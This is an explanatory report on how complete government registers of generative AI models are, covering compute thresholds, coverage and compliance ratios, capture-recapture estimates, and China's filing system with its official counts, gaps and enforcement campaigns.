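# How complete government registers of generative AI models are, and how their gaps can be closed

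## What a model register records, and what it means for one to be complete

A model register is an official record of artificial intelligence (AI) models, the services that run on them, or the companies that develop them. The registers described here concern generative AI, meaning models that produce text, images, sound, video or computer code. China requires providers of public generative AI services to file them with the authorities, the European Union requires developers of the largest models to notify the European Commission, and New York has opened a registration portal for large developers. Each register covers some of the models that exist, but the share it covers may differ from the share it was meant to cover. Both depend largely on choices legislators made before any company registered.

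### Why governments want registers

In *It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models*, published by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace in July 2023, Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly complained that policymakers knew only what companies had chosen to disclose about their generative models, and that even the companies could only guess what their competitors were building. They proposed national registries for models near or slightly above the level of OpenAI's GPT-4, which had been released four months earlier. Developers would confidentially tell the government each model's size, training methods, training data and known capabilities, but would not hand over the model itself. Deploying an unregistered model or using its services would be illegal, which would give customers a reason to ask for proof of registration.

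The three also expected companies that meant no harm to comply with a registry, and thought anyone who dodged such a light requirement would deserve a closer look from law enforcement. This seems right, but the authority first has to find out who stayed away. A register has no record of a developer who never contacted it, so the authority needs a second source of information about which models exist.

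*AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024), which Hadfield also co-wrote, develops the idea in more detail. It gives four purposes for a register: monitoring what the leading models can do, finding the models to which existing rules apply, giving legislators a basis for new rules, and building technical expertise inside government. It draws on precedents from other industries. The US Food and Drug Administration registers food facilities, drug manufacturers and medical devices, and the European chemicals regulation REACH covers every substance that a company makes or imports in quantities above one tonne a year. To enforce registration, the paper proposes fines set as a percentage of annual turnover and a duty on business customers to check that a model is on the register.

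Governments have since enacted parts of this, unevenly. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, which is no longer in force, required companies to tell the federal government about plans to train frontier models, the most capable of their time, and to share the results of adversarial safety tests. According to *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025), the order never required companies to run particular evaluations or to report that a particular capability had emerged. The AI Act of 2024 introduced the European notification duty. New York's portal opened on November 10, 2026, and large developers must register by January 1, 2027, according to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026).

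China announced its national algorithm registry earlier, in 2021, and for a different purpose. McKernon and colleagues describe it as a tool mainly for managing the effect of generative AI on public opinion. An authority with that purpose has little reason to register a model that only a company's own engineers use, but one worried about dangerous capabilities might want to register such a model first.

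### Filing, notification, registration and licensing

The legal vocabulary is loose, so this report uses the following definitions. Filing (*beian* in Chinese) means China's national procedure for a generative AI service that runs on its provider's own or independently deployed model. China also has a lighter local procedure, *dengji*, usually translated as registration, for applications that call an already filed model. Notification means the duty under the EU's AI Act to tell the European Commission that a model meets the legal conditions for "systemic risk", the Act's upper tier. Elsewhere, registration means giving an authority prescribed information for its records.

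Licensing goes further than registration, because the company must wait for the authority's approval before acting. McKernon and colleagues deliberately left licensing out of their design because they thought safety evaluations were too immature for a regulator to decide confidently which models to refuse. They thought a register could collect the evidence for such decisions later.

A procedure's name does not settle whether it is registration or licensing. An American executive order of June 2026 asks developers to give the government early access to certain models voluntarily, and Mondaq, a site for legal commentary, notes that the text expressly disclaims any mandatory licensing or preclearance. The Center for American Progress, a think tank, nevertheless calls the result de facto licensing, because in the same month the administration used export controls to force two of Anthropic's models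 out of public access. The difference affects how complete a register is, because developers who think they might be refused have a motive to stay out or to describe their product as something else, while those who expect only paperwork have little to lose by registering.

### What triggers the duty

A legislator has to choose the event or property that obliges a company to report a model. Public release is the simplest candidate, since anyone can observe it. McKernon and colleagues propose that developers register a model before giving the public access. Earlier registration would warn regulators sooner, but the information would be less reliable, and developers would have to report many experimental models that are never released. Their paper acknowledges that a model can do harm before release, for instance if its developers lose control of it during testing or if somebody steals it. Other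 writers accept the extra burden of earlier registration. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), for example, lists notifying the government before a frontier training run among the requirements for companies.

Capability would be the most direct trigger for registration, because regulators are worried about dangerous abilities. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) defines frontier AI by capability, with no fixed threshold for size or computation. That definition works for a survey but is hard to use as a legal trigger because, as *Domestic frontier AI regulation* points out, developers and regulators often learn what a system can do only after training, or even after deployment. Governments therefore use training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, as a stand-in.

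The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, a single addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format that computers use for decimals. (FLOP per second, which looks almost the same, measures the speed of a chip.) For the language models in common use a rule of thumb gives the total:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the numbers inside the model that training adjusts, and a token is a word or a piece of one. Running one token through the model takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to correct the parameters afterwards takes about four more, which makes six. A model with 400 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens, comes to

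6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP.

That is more than three times the European threshold of 10^25 and a little over a third of the 10^26 threshold in the American state laws. The same model is therefore presumed to be a systemic-risk model in the EU but falls outside the frontier category in New York. Its developer would have to train it on about 42 trillion tokens to exceed the American threshold.

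Many recent models use only a fraction of their parameters for any one token, and for these the rule should count only the active parameters. The rule also leaves out most of what happens after the main training run. New York's definition, as National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* explains, counts later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and other material modifications by the developer, so an outsider's estimate from the main run alone may be too low. Many leading developers publish neither of the numbers the rule needs, so an authority has to rely on the company's own count.

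Revenue thresholds usually apply in addition to another criterion. New York requires registration only from frontier developers whose revenue, combined with their affiliates', exceeded $500 million in the preceding calendar year. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) gives the usual reason for such thresholds, which is to spare some firms a burden that could stifle innovation. It also notes the drawback that a threshold divides firms sharply into those with duties and those without, even though most risks vary continuously.

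McKernon and colleagues tried to reduce this problem by using several measures at once. In their illustrative scheme, a developer would register any model with at least 10^26 FLOP of training compute, 10^14 training tokens, or 10^12 active parameters. A much lower compute threshold of 10^23 FLOP would apply to models for dangerous fields such as biological weapons. The 400-billion-parameter model above falls short of all three general thresholds. They also warned that better algorithms let later models do more with the same compute, so any fixed threshold needs regular revision.

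### What the register lists

The other choice is whether each entry covers a developer, a family of models, a single version or a service. This determines what readers can learn from the register. OpenAI's GPT-3 was a family of eight models of widely differing sizes at publication, and McKernon and colleagues counted at least fifty under that name by 2024. Requiring a full entry for each would overwhelm developers and officials, but a single entry for "GPT-3" would hide nearly everything about the individual models.

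The proposed compromise was a single entry for each model family, describing its most capable version in full. If a new version exceeded its predecessors by a margin such as 20% in size, compute or training data, the developer would make a complete new submission. Otherwise, the developer would report only the new version's name. Developers would confirm or correct their entries twice a year, and a model released more than two years after the family's first registration would start a new family.

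New York registers large developers, and information about their models comes from the transparency reports they must publish when they deploy a new or substantially modified model. China's filings cover services. One model can power many services, and a provider can replace the model behind a service without renaming the service, so a count of services can overstate or understate the number of models.

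### Three gaps and two ratios

Once the trigger and the unit of entry are fixed, a model can be missing in three ways. A scope gap consists of models that the law does not require anyone to register, such as one just under a compute threshold. A compliance gap consists of models that someone should have registered but did not. A detail gap, which is less visible, occurs when an entry covers a model but does not identify it, as when a developer puts a new version on the market under an old name.

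Suppose that 100 models exist, that the law covers 60 of them, and that developers have registered 48.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance | 48 registered / 60 in scope | 80% |
| Coverage | 48 registered / 100 existing | 48% |

An official who reports 80% coverage and a critic who reports 48% are both correct, because the official counts only the 60 models the law covers and the critic counts all 100. Of the 52 models missing from the register, 40 are outside the law (the scope gap) and 12 are covered but unregistered (the compliance gap). Perfect enforcement would raise coverage of all models to 60%. Extending the law to all 100 models would raise it to 80% if the compliance rate stayed the same, but the rate would probably fall, since the newly covered developers might be smaller and harder to find.

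Neither ratio reflects the detail gap. If 18 of the 48 models appear only under the name of an older version, a reader can identify only the other 30. The ratios also give every model the same weight, but a register that omits the country's most capable model may be worse than one that omits thirty minor variants.

Compliance corresponds to what other fields call completeness. *Completeness of cancer registration* uses the word for the share of eligible patients that a cancer registry has found, and adds that registries rarely report this figure because it is hard to measure. For AI models, it can be unclear even which models are eligible. In October 2026, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Conner, 2026) observed that the government had not published the American framework and that which models it covered was an open question.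 Outsiders cannot calculate a compliance rate without knowing which models a rule covers.

### Estimating how many models exist

The number registered is easy to count. The hard part is the denominator, and here statisticians have a method that began with fish. As *Accuracy of fatal occupational injury registration in a high-income country* recounts, the Danish biologist Carl Georg Johannes Petersen estimated the stock of plaice in a fjord in the 1890s by what people now call capture-recapture. Later researchers applied it to official records. It takes two lists of the same population and the overlap between them:

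N = n1 × n2 / m

Here n1 and n2 are the lengths of the lists, m is the number of items on both, and N is the estimated total. Suppose a register lists 50 models. A researcher working independently finds 40 models that belong on it, and 25 of those are already listed. The register contains 25/40, or 62.5%, of the researcher's sample. If it contains the same share of all the models that belong on it, its 50 entries are 62.5% of the total, and the total is 80. The two lists together name 65 different models, so about 15 are on neither.

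The estimate assumes that the lists are independent, meaning that being on one doesn't change a model's chance of being on the other. This will often be false for AI models, because the developers of famous models have lawyers who register them, and researchers notice famous models first. Suppose there are 50 famous models and 100 obscure ones, 150 in total. The register contains 40 of the famous models and 10 of the obscure ones, and the researcher finds 30 of the famous and 10 of the obscure. If the overlap within each group is due to chance alone, the lists share 24 famous models and one obscure one. As before, the lists have 50 and 40 models with 25 in common, so the formula again gives a total of 80. The register therefore appears to be 62.5% complete when it is only 33% complete.

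Medical registries have the same problem. *Data quality in population-based cancer registration*, an assessment of a registry in north-west England, warns that the method overstates completeness when its sources depend on each other, as death certificates and post-mortem reports do. The method can also understate completeness when sources overlap less than chance would predict. In *Bayesian estimation of a cancer population by capture-recapture with individual capture heterogeneity*, two such sources gave an estimate of 958 breast cancer cases, while pooling them and comparing them with a third source gave 803. A Chinese register and an English-language leaderboard might well have the same effect, because each tends to list models the other misses. A third list helps, as it did in that study, because it allows a test for dependence.

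Inconsistent names can also make the estimate too high. If five of the 25 shared models have different names on the two lists and the researcher fails to match them, m drops to 20 and the estimate rises from 80 to 100. The researcher may then mistake the detail gap for a compliance gap.

The method cannot account for models that no list-maker could have found. *Completeness Evaluation of Adult-Population-Based Cancer Registries*, a systematic review, similarly notes that capture-recapture and related techniques cannot detect unreported cases outside the routine channels of notification. An estimate built from public lists covers only the models that had some chance of appearing on them, so it leaves out any model that its developer has neither released nor announced.

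## China's filing system for generative AI services

China's register is the oldest described here, and outside researchers have collected more than 6,000 records from it. The entries describe services and algorithms that companies offer to the public, so the official totals do not show how many models underlie them.

### Which services the law covers

The duty comes from the *生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法* (Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, 2023). The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the national internet regulator, issued the Measures with the agreement of six other departments, and they took effect on August 15, 2023.

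Under Article 2, the Measures apply to anyone who uses generative AI to offer the public in mainland China a service that produces text, images, audio, video or similar content. Under Article 22, a company that offers the technology through an application programming interface (API), which lets other programs use it, also counts as a provider. The Measures don't cover companies, universities and research institutes that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the domestic public. A laboratory can therefore train a model of any size and use it internally without filing under them.

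Article 17 narrows the duty further, to services with "public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capability". Their providers must carry out a security assessment, enter the algorithm in an official register, and report later changes and cancellations. The phrase comes from older rules on internet services, which 李 and 徐 quote in *一文浅析用户部署或使用DeepSeek等大模型AI需要注意的法律问题*, an article from the law firm Guantao. Those rules list forums, blogs, chat rooms, public accounts, short video, live-streaming and mini-programs (small apps that run inside a larger one), along with any other service that gives the public a channel for expressing opinions or can mobilise people for particular activities.

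In practice the authorities read the phrase broadly, even though chatbots are not on that list and a provider might argue that a program answering one person at a time is not a forum. *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, for which the pseudonymous author Bit Wise interviewed Chinese lawyers between April and June 2024, found that the phrase covers all the usual chatbots and image generators, and perhaps some products meant only for business customers.

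An early estimate gives some idea of how much the limits on scope leave out. In May 2024 the Chinese news outlet 36kr estimated that China had 305 models and that about 45% of them, or roughly 137, had completed filing. Bit Wise notes that academic institutions had developed 60 of the 305 and may never have intended to put them online. If none of the filed models was academic, about 56% of the other 245 had completed filing. The 56% is closer to a measure of compliance than the 45%, which measures coverage, but it still counts as missing any commercial model that was waiting for approval or had not launched.

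### Two registers side by side

Article 17 refers to an existing procedure in the March 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms. Under those rules, a provider has ten working days after starting a service to enter its algorithm in the algorithm register. The provider submits its name, the form and field of the service, the type of algorithm, a self-assessment report and the text it proposes to publish. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2022), the CAC released the first thirty entries in August 2022, including algorithms from Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance.

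In January 2023, further rules extended this register to "deep synthesis", the Chinese legal term for technology that generates text, speech, music, images or virtual people, which largely overlaps with generative AI. Both the company that offers such a service and the company that supplies the technology behind it must make an entry, as the law firm Han Kun (2023) explains, so one model can have several entries. Baidu entered its ERNIE model once as a service provider, for its consumer app and website, and again as technical support, for its products for business customers.

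Regulators added a second procedure, the filing, to the algorithm register, although the wording of Article 17 suggests that a chatbot only has to go through the register. The lawyers who spoke to Bit Wise described the algorithm register as largely a formality. For a filing, officials test the model themselves before it goes online, sometimes over several rounds. A company usually completes the algorithm entry first and then, if its product is open to the public, the filing.

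Applications that need only registration go through the local CAC office. Under the Guangzhou government's guide for companies in the city, *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, these applications do not require a security assessment report.

| Procedure | What it covers | Who handles it | Security assessment report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm register | Algorithms, including those for deep synthesis | CAC, through its online system | Self-assessment |
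| Filing | Services that run on the provider's own or independently deployed model | Provincial office, then the CAC | Required |
| Registration | Applications that call a filed model | Local office | Not required |

### How a service gets its number

The Guangzhou guide sets out the route to a filing number roughly as follows:

1. The company contacts the provincial office of the CAC and receives the filing form.
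2. It prepares the documents. Besides the security assessment report they include a service agreement, a privacy policy, the rules for labelling training data, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions.
3. It assesses the model itself and sets up test accounts for the officials, some with its additional content filters and some without.
4. The provincial office checks the documents and tests the model. If the result is unsatisfactory, the company changes the documents or the model and applies again.
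5. The provincial office passes the case to the CAC, which repeats the review and either issues a number or makes the company start over.

Other provinces may work differently. Some of Bit Wise's sources thought provincial offices ran their own tests, while others believed they only forwarded the paperwork.

A national standard in force since November 2025 describes what the security assessment should contain. CSET's English translation, *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026), lists 31 types of risk. Seventeen concern political and otherwise prohibited content or discrimination, and the rest include copyright, privacy and, for sensitive uses, accuracy. The company needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90% of the sampled answers must be free of all 31 risks. The company also needs at least 500 questions that the model should refuse and another 500 that it should not refuse,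 so that a model cannot pass by declining to discuss China's political system or history at all. A filing number therefore shows that a service passed a test of its content, but provides little information about how capable the model is.

Scholars disagree about whether the system amounts to licensing. Bit Wise quotes Angela Huyue Zhang, who wrote that many firms now merely have to register their security assessments with local offices. It also quotes Matt Sheehan, who wrote that regulators withheld acceptance until a model satisfied them. The two may partly be describing different procedures, since Zhang's account fits registration and Sheehan's fits filing. The evidence on filing favours Sheehan's account, because officials test the model first and can keep it offline.

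Companies don't formally fail the review; they adjust the model and try again, possibly for a long time. The CAC publishes only the services that pass, so the public record doesn't show which ones are stuck in review. Bit Wise expects some companies to turn to business customers or launch abroad first while they wait. Either choice would be legal and would keep a working model off the list, at least for a while.

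### What the public can see

Trivium China's *Seeking the next DeepSeek*, a research firm's analysis of the records, reproduces everything the CAC had released up to April 2025. Each published entry gives a number, an approval date, the name of the algorithm or service, the company and its province. Where applicable, it also includes a brief description, the intended market (businesses or consumers), and the app or website that contains the product. No field records the model's size, training compute or version.

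Officials can find out more than the public. They have the test accounts and the documents, and Article 19 of the Interim Measures obliges providers to explain, on request, the source, scale and type of their training data and how their algorithms work. Assessors and inspectors must keep trade secrets confidential. 刘 (2025), in *算法推荐服务提供者备案义务的困境检视与制度完善*, criticises the algorithm register for lacking a proper mechanism for public disclosure and for leaving the limits of its content unclear.

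The Cyberspace Administration of China's notice of November 20, 2026, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), repeats that live applications must show which filed or registered service they use by giving the model's name and its filing or registration number, either in a prominent place or on the product's details page. Anyone can therefore check a sample of apps for these numbers, which is one of the few ways to test compliance from outside. The check covers only products that the tester can find, and a correct number doesn't show which version of the model is running.

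### The official count

The CAC now publishes its totals every two months. The November notice is the most recent, and its figures run to October 31.

| At the end of | Filed services | Registered applications |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | 302 | 105 |
| March 2025 | 346 | – |
| December 2025 | 748 | 435 |
| June 2026 | 988 | 598 |
| August 2026 | 1,112 | 731 |
| October 2026 | 1,245 | 955 |

MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) gives the totals for the end of 2025 and that year's additions, 446 filings and 330 registrations. The row for 2024 shows the totals minus the additions. The June figures come from Yicai's *国家网信办：截至6月30日累计有988款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026), and the August figures from ABC Color's *China eleva a 1.245 los servicios de IA generativa registrados* (2026).

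Filings grew faster in 2026 than in 2025, with 497 in the first ten months. Registrations have recently grown even faster. Local offices added 224 in September and October, compared with 163 in the first half of the year. Much of the recent growth therefore comes from new applications built on models that already had an entry.

Adding up the individual notices shows something else about the totals. Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* records 48 new filings for January and February 2026, and a later notice from the same tracker, Digital Policy Alert, has 72 for March and April. The next three notices announced 120, 124 and 133. Together with the 748 from the end of 2025 they make

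748 + 48 + 72 + 120 + 124 + 133 = 1,245,

which is exactly the official total. The registrations add up in the same way, to 955. So in ten months nothing came off either list. Article 17 requires companies to report cancellations, and among more than a thousand commercial products some have presumably closed. The likeliest explanation is that the CAC counts every service that ever completed the procedure, including those that no longer exist.

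The total doesn't count distinct models either. ABC Color cautions that the figures equal neither the number of models developed in China nor the number of companies in the business. A filing by Mercedes-Benz, for example, added an entry to the list without adding a new Chinese base model. The Beijing government's *Beijing's First Foreign-Invested Enterprise's Large Model Passes State Filing* reports that the carmaker obtained national approval for a "large model" that handles voice commands and navigation in one of its electric cars. The model uses AI generation from Skylark, which belongs to Douyin, ByteDance's Chinese video platform. Mercedes may run its own adapted copy, which would explain why it went through filing instead of registration.

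### What outside researchers found in the records

The CAC's bimonthly totals leave out the algorithm register, which is much larger. Trivium China combined the two sets of records in one spreadsheet and counted 3,739 entries in April 2025: 3,234 deep synthesis entries from the algorithm register and 505 entries from the newer lists. The official number of filings at that time was 346. Registered applications probably account for the other 159 entries on the newer lists, since there were already 105 at the end of 2024.

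Alibaba and its affiliates had 66 entries, more than any other company, and DeepSeek had three. Alibaba's entries included a model for its logistics arm, a customer service chatbot for its shopping site Tmall, a dance video generator and a tool that writes minutes of video meetings. The number of entries reflects how many products and subsidiaries a company has, and is a poor guide to who develops the strongest models.

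The register is also a poor guide to how many models Chinese companies have built from scratch. The words "large model" appear in 971 entries, but Trivium suspects that most of these are lightly adapted copies of DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen or Meta's Llama. Trivium suggests looking instead at the 1,104 entries for tools that companies sell to other businesses through an API, reasoning that a firm that can do this is more likely to have serious technology of its own. This seems a reasonable first filter, though a company reselling somebody else's model could pass it too.

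Trivium warns that the spreadsheet contains a few duplicates, and it checked only samples of the information it added to the official records. For example, DeepSeek's chatbot sorted the entries by industry, and Trivium reviewed 500 of those classifications. The 2,353 company names include subsidiaries of the same groups, so the report gives a rough figure of 2,000 companies. These problems affect the breakdowns more than the total.

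In *China's AI Landscape*, Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab later assembled more than 6,000 records, running to November 2025. She built partly on Trivium's work and likewise warns that the data are imperfectly cleaned and may have gaps. She distinguishes developing models, in which she includes fine-tuning an open-source model, from deploying existing ones. She also notes that the system does not cover AI that companies use only internally, non-public research such as military work, or operations overseas.

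*Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance* (2026) gives a lower total for the same month, 5,822 unique entries from 3,787 entities, even though it includes recommendation algorithms and Qian does not. Nearly 88% of its entries, or about 5,100, are for generative AI. Qian's figure exceeds 5,100 by roughly the number of entries in the separate lists of filings and registrations (1,183 by the end of 2025), perhaps because the paper counted only the algorithm register.

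None of the three datasets can show how complete the register is, because all three are copies of the same official records. A service with no entry in those records is missing from all three datasets, so capture-recapture cannot be used to estimate how many services are missing.

### Many models under one name

Qian's most important finding for the question of completeness is that entries follow families of models. DeepSeek's V3 and its reasoning model R1 both come under a single entry called "DeepSeek", which dates from the first filing. Her list of 2025 releases contains more than ten models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and the start-up Moonshot, and in the register they appear as DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi. (Trivium's three records for DeepSeek probably reflect the overlap between the two registers.)

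This hides differences between the versions that customers could use. Alibaba Cloud's *DeepSeek*, a February 2026 manual for customers in the Beijing region, lists V3.1, V3.2, V3.2-exp and R1 as available. Programmers still type "deepseek-r1" to use R1, but they now get the May 2025 version instead of the January original. According to the manual, the newer version reasons much better on complex tasks but takes longer to answer.

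More versions followed. In late November 2026, etnet's *中國AI大模型周調用量環比增近50%* (2026) reported that DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash and V4.1-Flash-1017 were both heavily used on OpenRouter, a marketplace that gives programmers access to many companies' models. V4.1-Flash-1017 processed 100 trillion tokens in a week, more than the eight other models in the ranking combined.

That makes at least eight versions: V3, two of R1, V3.1, two of V3.2 and two of V4.1. The register's coverage of DeepSeek is 100% when counted by family, because the family has an entry, but at most one in eight when counted by version, because the entry can show only the version that DeepSeek first filed. Qian's data end in November 2025, so DeepSeek may have filed V4.1 separately since then, which would slightly raise the coverage by version.

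The law requires companies to report changes. Qian writes that the deep synthesis entries were meant to track updates, but that only a few developers submitted new versions, in 2022 and 2023. The latest official notice records only one change in September and October 2026 among the 1,112 filings that existed at the end of August, though Chinese developers surely updated more than one model in those two months.

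The national standard may explain some of this. It says providers should have a management mechanism for conducting a new in-house safety assessment after an important update, but that section does not mention going back to the regulator. CSET, in its introduction to the translation, also questions how far the authorities can enforce the stricter parts of the standard when companies replace their models so quickly.

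Yicai's *国家网信办：7月至8月新增124款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026) mentions seven new filings for services that run on the phone itself, and the CAC added three more in September and October. For such services, the standard requires repeated reminders to users who have not installed a major update for a long time. Two people can therefore be using different models under the same filing number at the same time.

The rules now go further for services that imitate a human personality and keep up an emotional relationship with the user. Since July 2026, their providers have had to carry out a new security assessment when new technology substantially changes the service. *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (解, 任 and 周, 2026) explains that they must also do so when the service reaches one million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users. The provider sends the report to the provincial office, so officials will learn of the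 change, though the public entry may look the same.

### Subsidies and delays

Many local governments in China pay companies to file, which gives them an incentive separate from the law. Qian found dozens of cities offering one-time rewards of between 500,000 and 5 million yuan per filing, or about $71,500 to $715,000. Shanghai's Xuhui district raised its reward from 2 million to 5 million yuan between 2023 and 2025. Hangzhou offers 50 million yuan for foundation models trained on more than 10 billion tokens. That threshold is low, since the 400-billion-parameter model in the earlier example used 15 trillion tokens, 1,500 times as many.

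Local governments use the filing totals to advertise themselves. In January 2026, the Beijing government announced in *Beijing Ranks First Nationwide in Both AI Model Registration Quantity* (2026) that the city had more than 200 filed models, 30% of the national total.

Such rewards can inflate the count if a company files a marginal product it would otherwise have dropped, or splits one product into two. They can also lead a company to file in Shanghai instead of a poorer province, which changes the regional figures but not the national total. Qian suspects that some entries exist mainly because of the money, but nobody appears to have measured how many. Her observation that five provinces account for over 80% of the entries doesn't answer that question, because most of the large technology companies are based in those provinces, which would have the most entries even without subsidies.

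Rewards of half a million yuan or more probably give developers a strong motive to file, even if they fear refusal. The rewards may therefore make the register a more complete list of the services it is supposed to cover, but a worse measure of innovation.

The dates in the records also lag behind events. Qian puts the time from application to publication at two to five months, with large differences between cases, and advises readers to treat the dates as about three months late. After DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, new entries for the deployment of existing models surged about three months later, and those for newly developed models about six months later. Reading the approval dates as launch dates would place the response to R1 well after it happened. The delay may be getting shorter, at least in Beijing. GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months*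 (2026) cites Beijing officials who said in February 2026 that personal guidance for applicants had cut the average there to two months.

The waiting time also gives a rough estimate of how many services are under review. The CAC approved 257 filings between July and October 2026, about 64 a month. If applications arrive at the same rate and each takes two to five months, roughly 130 to 320 services are waiting at any moment. The official total for October does not include them, although a company must complete a model before submitting it.

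## Unfiled services in China and what the clean-up campaigns show

China's list omits services that went online without filing, as well as those waiting for approval. Most of the public evidence about unfiled services comes from the CAC's Qinglang ("clear and bright") campaigns, in which the regulator and its local offices focus on particular abuses for a few months. The AI campaigns of 2025 and 2026 both targeted unfiled services, but the CAC's published totals combine them with many other violations.

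### The campaigns of 2025 and 2026

The 2025 campaign began at the end of April, and the CAC planned for it to last three months. Officials planned to start with illegal AI applications and the labelling of AI-generated content, then move on to impersonation, rumours and pornography (China Daily, 2025). Mondaq's *2025年中国人工智能治理的关键进展*, a legal review of the year, lists unfiled models among the first phase's targets. By June 20 the authorities had dealt with more than 3,500 AI products, including mini-programs, web applications and AI agents, according to CGTN's *China tackles over 3,500 non-compliant AI products since April* (2025).

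An agent in these statistics can be a chatbot character with its own picture and profile, and a single platform may host thousands. Platforms in Shanghai took down about 2,700 agents. If the national total includes these, Shanghai accounts for over three quarters of it, probably because its officials supervise large platforms such as Xiaohongshu, Bilibili and the shopping company PDD.

According to TechNode, Shanghai also reported that 82 large models and 87 applications had completed registration there, and that three services had faced penalties for failing to meet registration requirements. These figures would give a compliance rate of 98% (169 of 172) only if officials had found and penalised every offender. Some of the 2,700 agents may also have lacked a required registration, since unregistered services were one of the six types of violation Shanghai was looking for.

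On April 30, 2026, the CAC announced its next campaign, which was to last four months. This time, failure to file or register was the first of the seven targets in the first phase, according to HK01's *網信辦開展為期4個月專項行動 重點整治AI應用亂象 嚴打假信息*. The other six were weak safety filters, unsafe training data, data poisoning (planting material to distort a model's answers), missing labels on AI-generated content, use of AI for illegal activities, and poor safety management of open-source models.

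The CAC reported the results of the first phase on July 6, in a statement reproduced in Yicai's *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第一阶段工作* (2026). The authorities had dealt with more than 14,000 websites, apps, agents and other AI products, and had taken down over 1,300 product listings and nine open-source datasets. Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026) reported the results of the second phase on September 2.

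| Phase | AI products | Items of content | Accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025, first phase | over 3,500 | over 960,000 | over 3,700 |
| 2026, first phase | over 14,000 | over 6 million | over 26,000 |
| 2026, second phase | over 2,400 | over 5.61 million | over 49,000 |

The September figures for products and content are lower than those from July, so they must cover the second phase alone, and they don't show that more providers had started filing. In that phase officials turned to fake news, violent content, impersonation and harm to minors, which explains why the number of accounts rose while the number of products fell. Xinhua's *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第二阶段工作* (2026) describes seven groups of example cases, none of which concerns filing.

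The increase from 3,500 products to 14,000 is also weak evidence of a growing compliance gap. The first phase lasted about seven weeks in 2025 and nearly ten in 2026, which accounts for some of the difference. There were probably more AI products to inspect in 2026, and officials may have looked harder.

### How officials and platforms find unfiled services

In 2026, Beijing's internet regulator combined self-inspections by platforms, routine patrols, technical screening and follow-up of tips. Officials in Guangdong added on-site inspections and had people review the results of the automated patrols.

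A platform can check the products it hosts against the CAC's published lists, provided it recognises which ones use generative AI. Officials on patrol can do the same for products they come across. Technical screening can cover more services. Digital Policy Alert's *Central Cyberspace Affairs Office reports first phase results* records that Jiangsu province screened AI-related domain names during the 2025 campaign and blocked risky ones. A domain name or web page can show that a site offers a chatbot, but somebody still has to find out whether its provider needed to file.

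The CAC also opened a special section for complaints about AI. Jiangsu set up its own channel for five kinds of violation, two of which the CAC's statement lists: data poisoning and missing labels. Complaints are probably more useful for finding bad content than missing filings, because users can easily notice an obscene picture but have little reason to look for a filing number.

Huawei's method addresses the compliance gap more directly. According to the CAC's July statement, the company added a special review of generative AI filings and content labels to its app store. A reviewer can ask for the number that live applications must display and look it up. This can stop an unfiled app before it reaches the public, whereas a patrol finds it afterwards. Xinhua reported that, by September, Huawei, Xiaomi, OPPO and vivo had adopted stricter entry rules for developers and were rechecking apps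 already in their stores. However, the official statements mention a check of filing status only at Huawei.

An app store cannot check a website that users open in a browser, and it may overlook a mini-program that runs inside another company's app. A developer could also show the filing number of one model while running a different model. Detecting that would require testing the model's outputs, since the filing number would be genuine.

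All these methods are more likely to find conspicuous products, such as a service on a large platform or one that produces pornography, than an innocuous chatbot on a small company's website. The products that officials found are therefore not a representative sample of AI products in China. Even if the CAC published the share of them that lacked a filing, that figure could not be applied to the whole market.

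### Penalties for unfiled services

Few published cases name a provider that failed to file. In July 2024, officials in Chongqing summoned the operators of two websites, Lingxiang Zhiwen AI (灵象智问AI) and Chongqing Shaobing Tuozhanmi (重庆哨兵拓展迷). Both had offered generative AI without a security assessment or a filing, and the officials ordered them to stop. Mondaq's account mentions no fine in either case.

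Officials acted against other providers for different reasons. In June 2025, Shanghai officials summoned the company behind Zhumengdao, an app for chatting with fictional characters, because its characters produced vulgar content. They told it to correct the problem immediately and improve its content review. In April 2026, the CAC had local officials act against three ByteDance products: the video editor Jianying, the character chat app Maoxiang and the image and video generator Jimeng. The sanctions were a summons, an order to correct the problem, a warning and strict treatment of the staff responsible. etnet's *【ＡＩ】內地網信部門查處多款字節AI產品，涉未落實生成合成內容標識要求* (2026) reported that the violation was inadequate labelling of AI-generated content.

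An order to stop is a serious penalty for a company with a popular product, but a small site may have little to lose and might reopen under another name. This would make small sites the most likely to skip filing and the hardest to count.

Some companies may fail to register because they misunderstand the rules. Mondaq's *企业AI备案了吗？*, a practical guide from August 2026, describes an unnamed company that added question-answering to its product by calling a filed model through an API. The company assumed that the model's filing also covered its product, but local officials disagreed and required it to complete the procedure. The guide says such cases are not isolated. It advises businesses to record the model's name, version and filing details, and not to rely on a salesperson's assurance that the supplier has filed.

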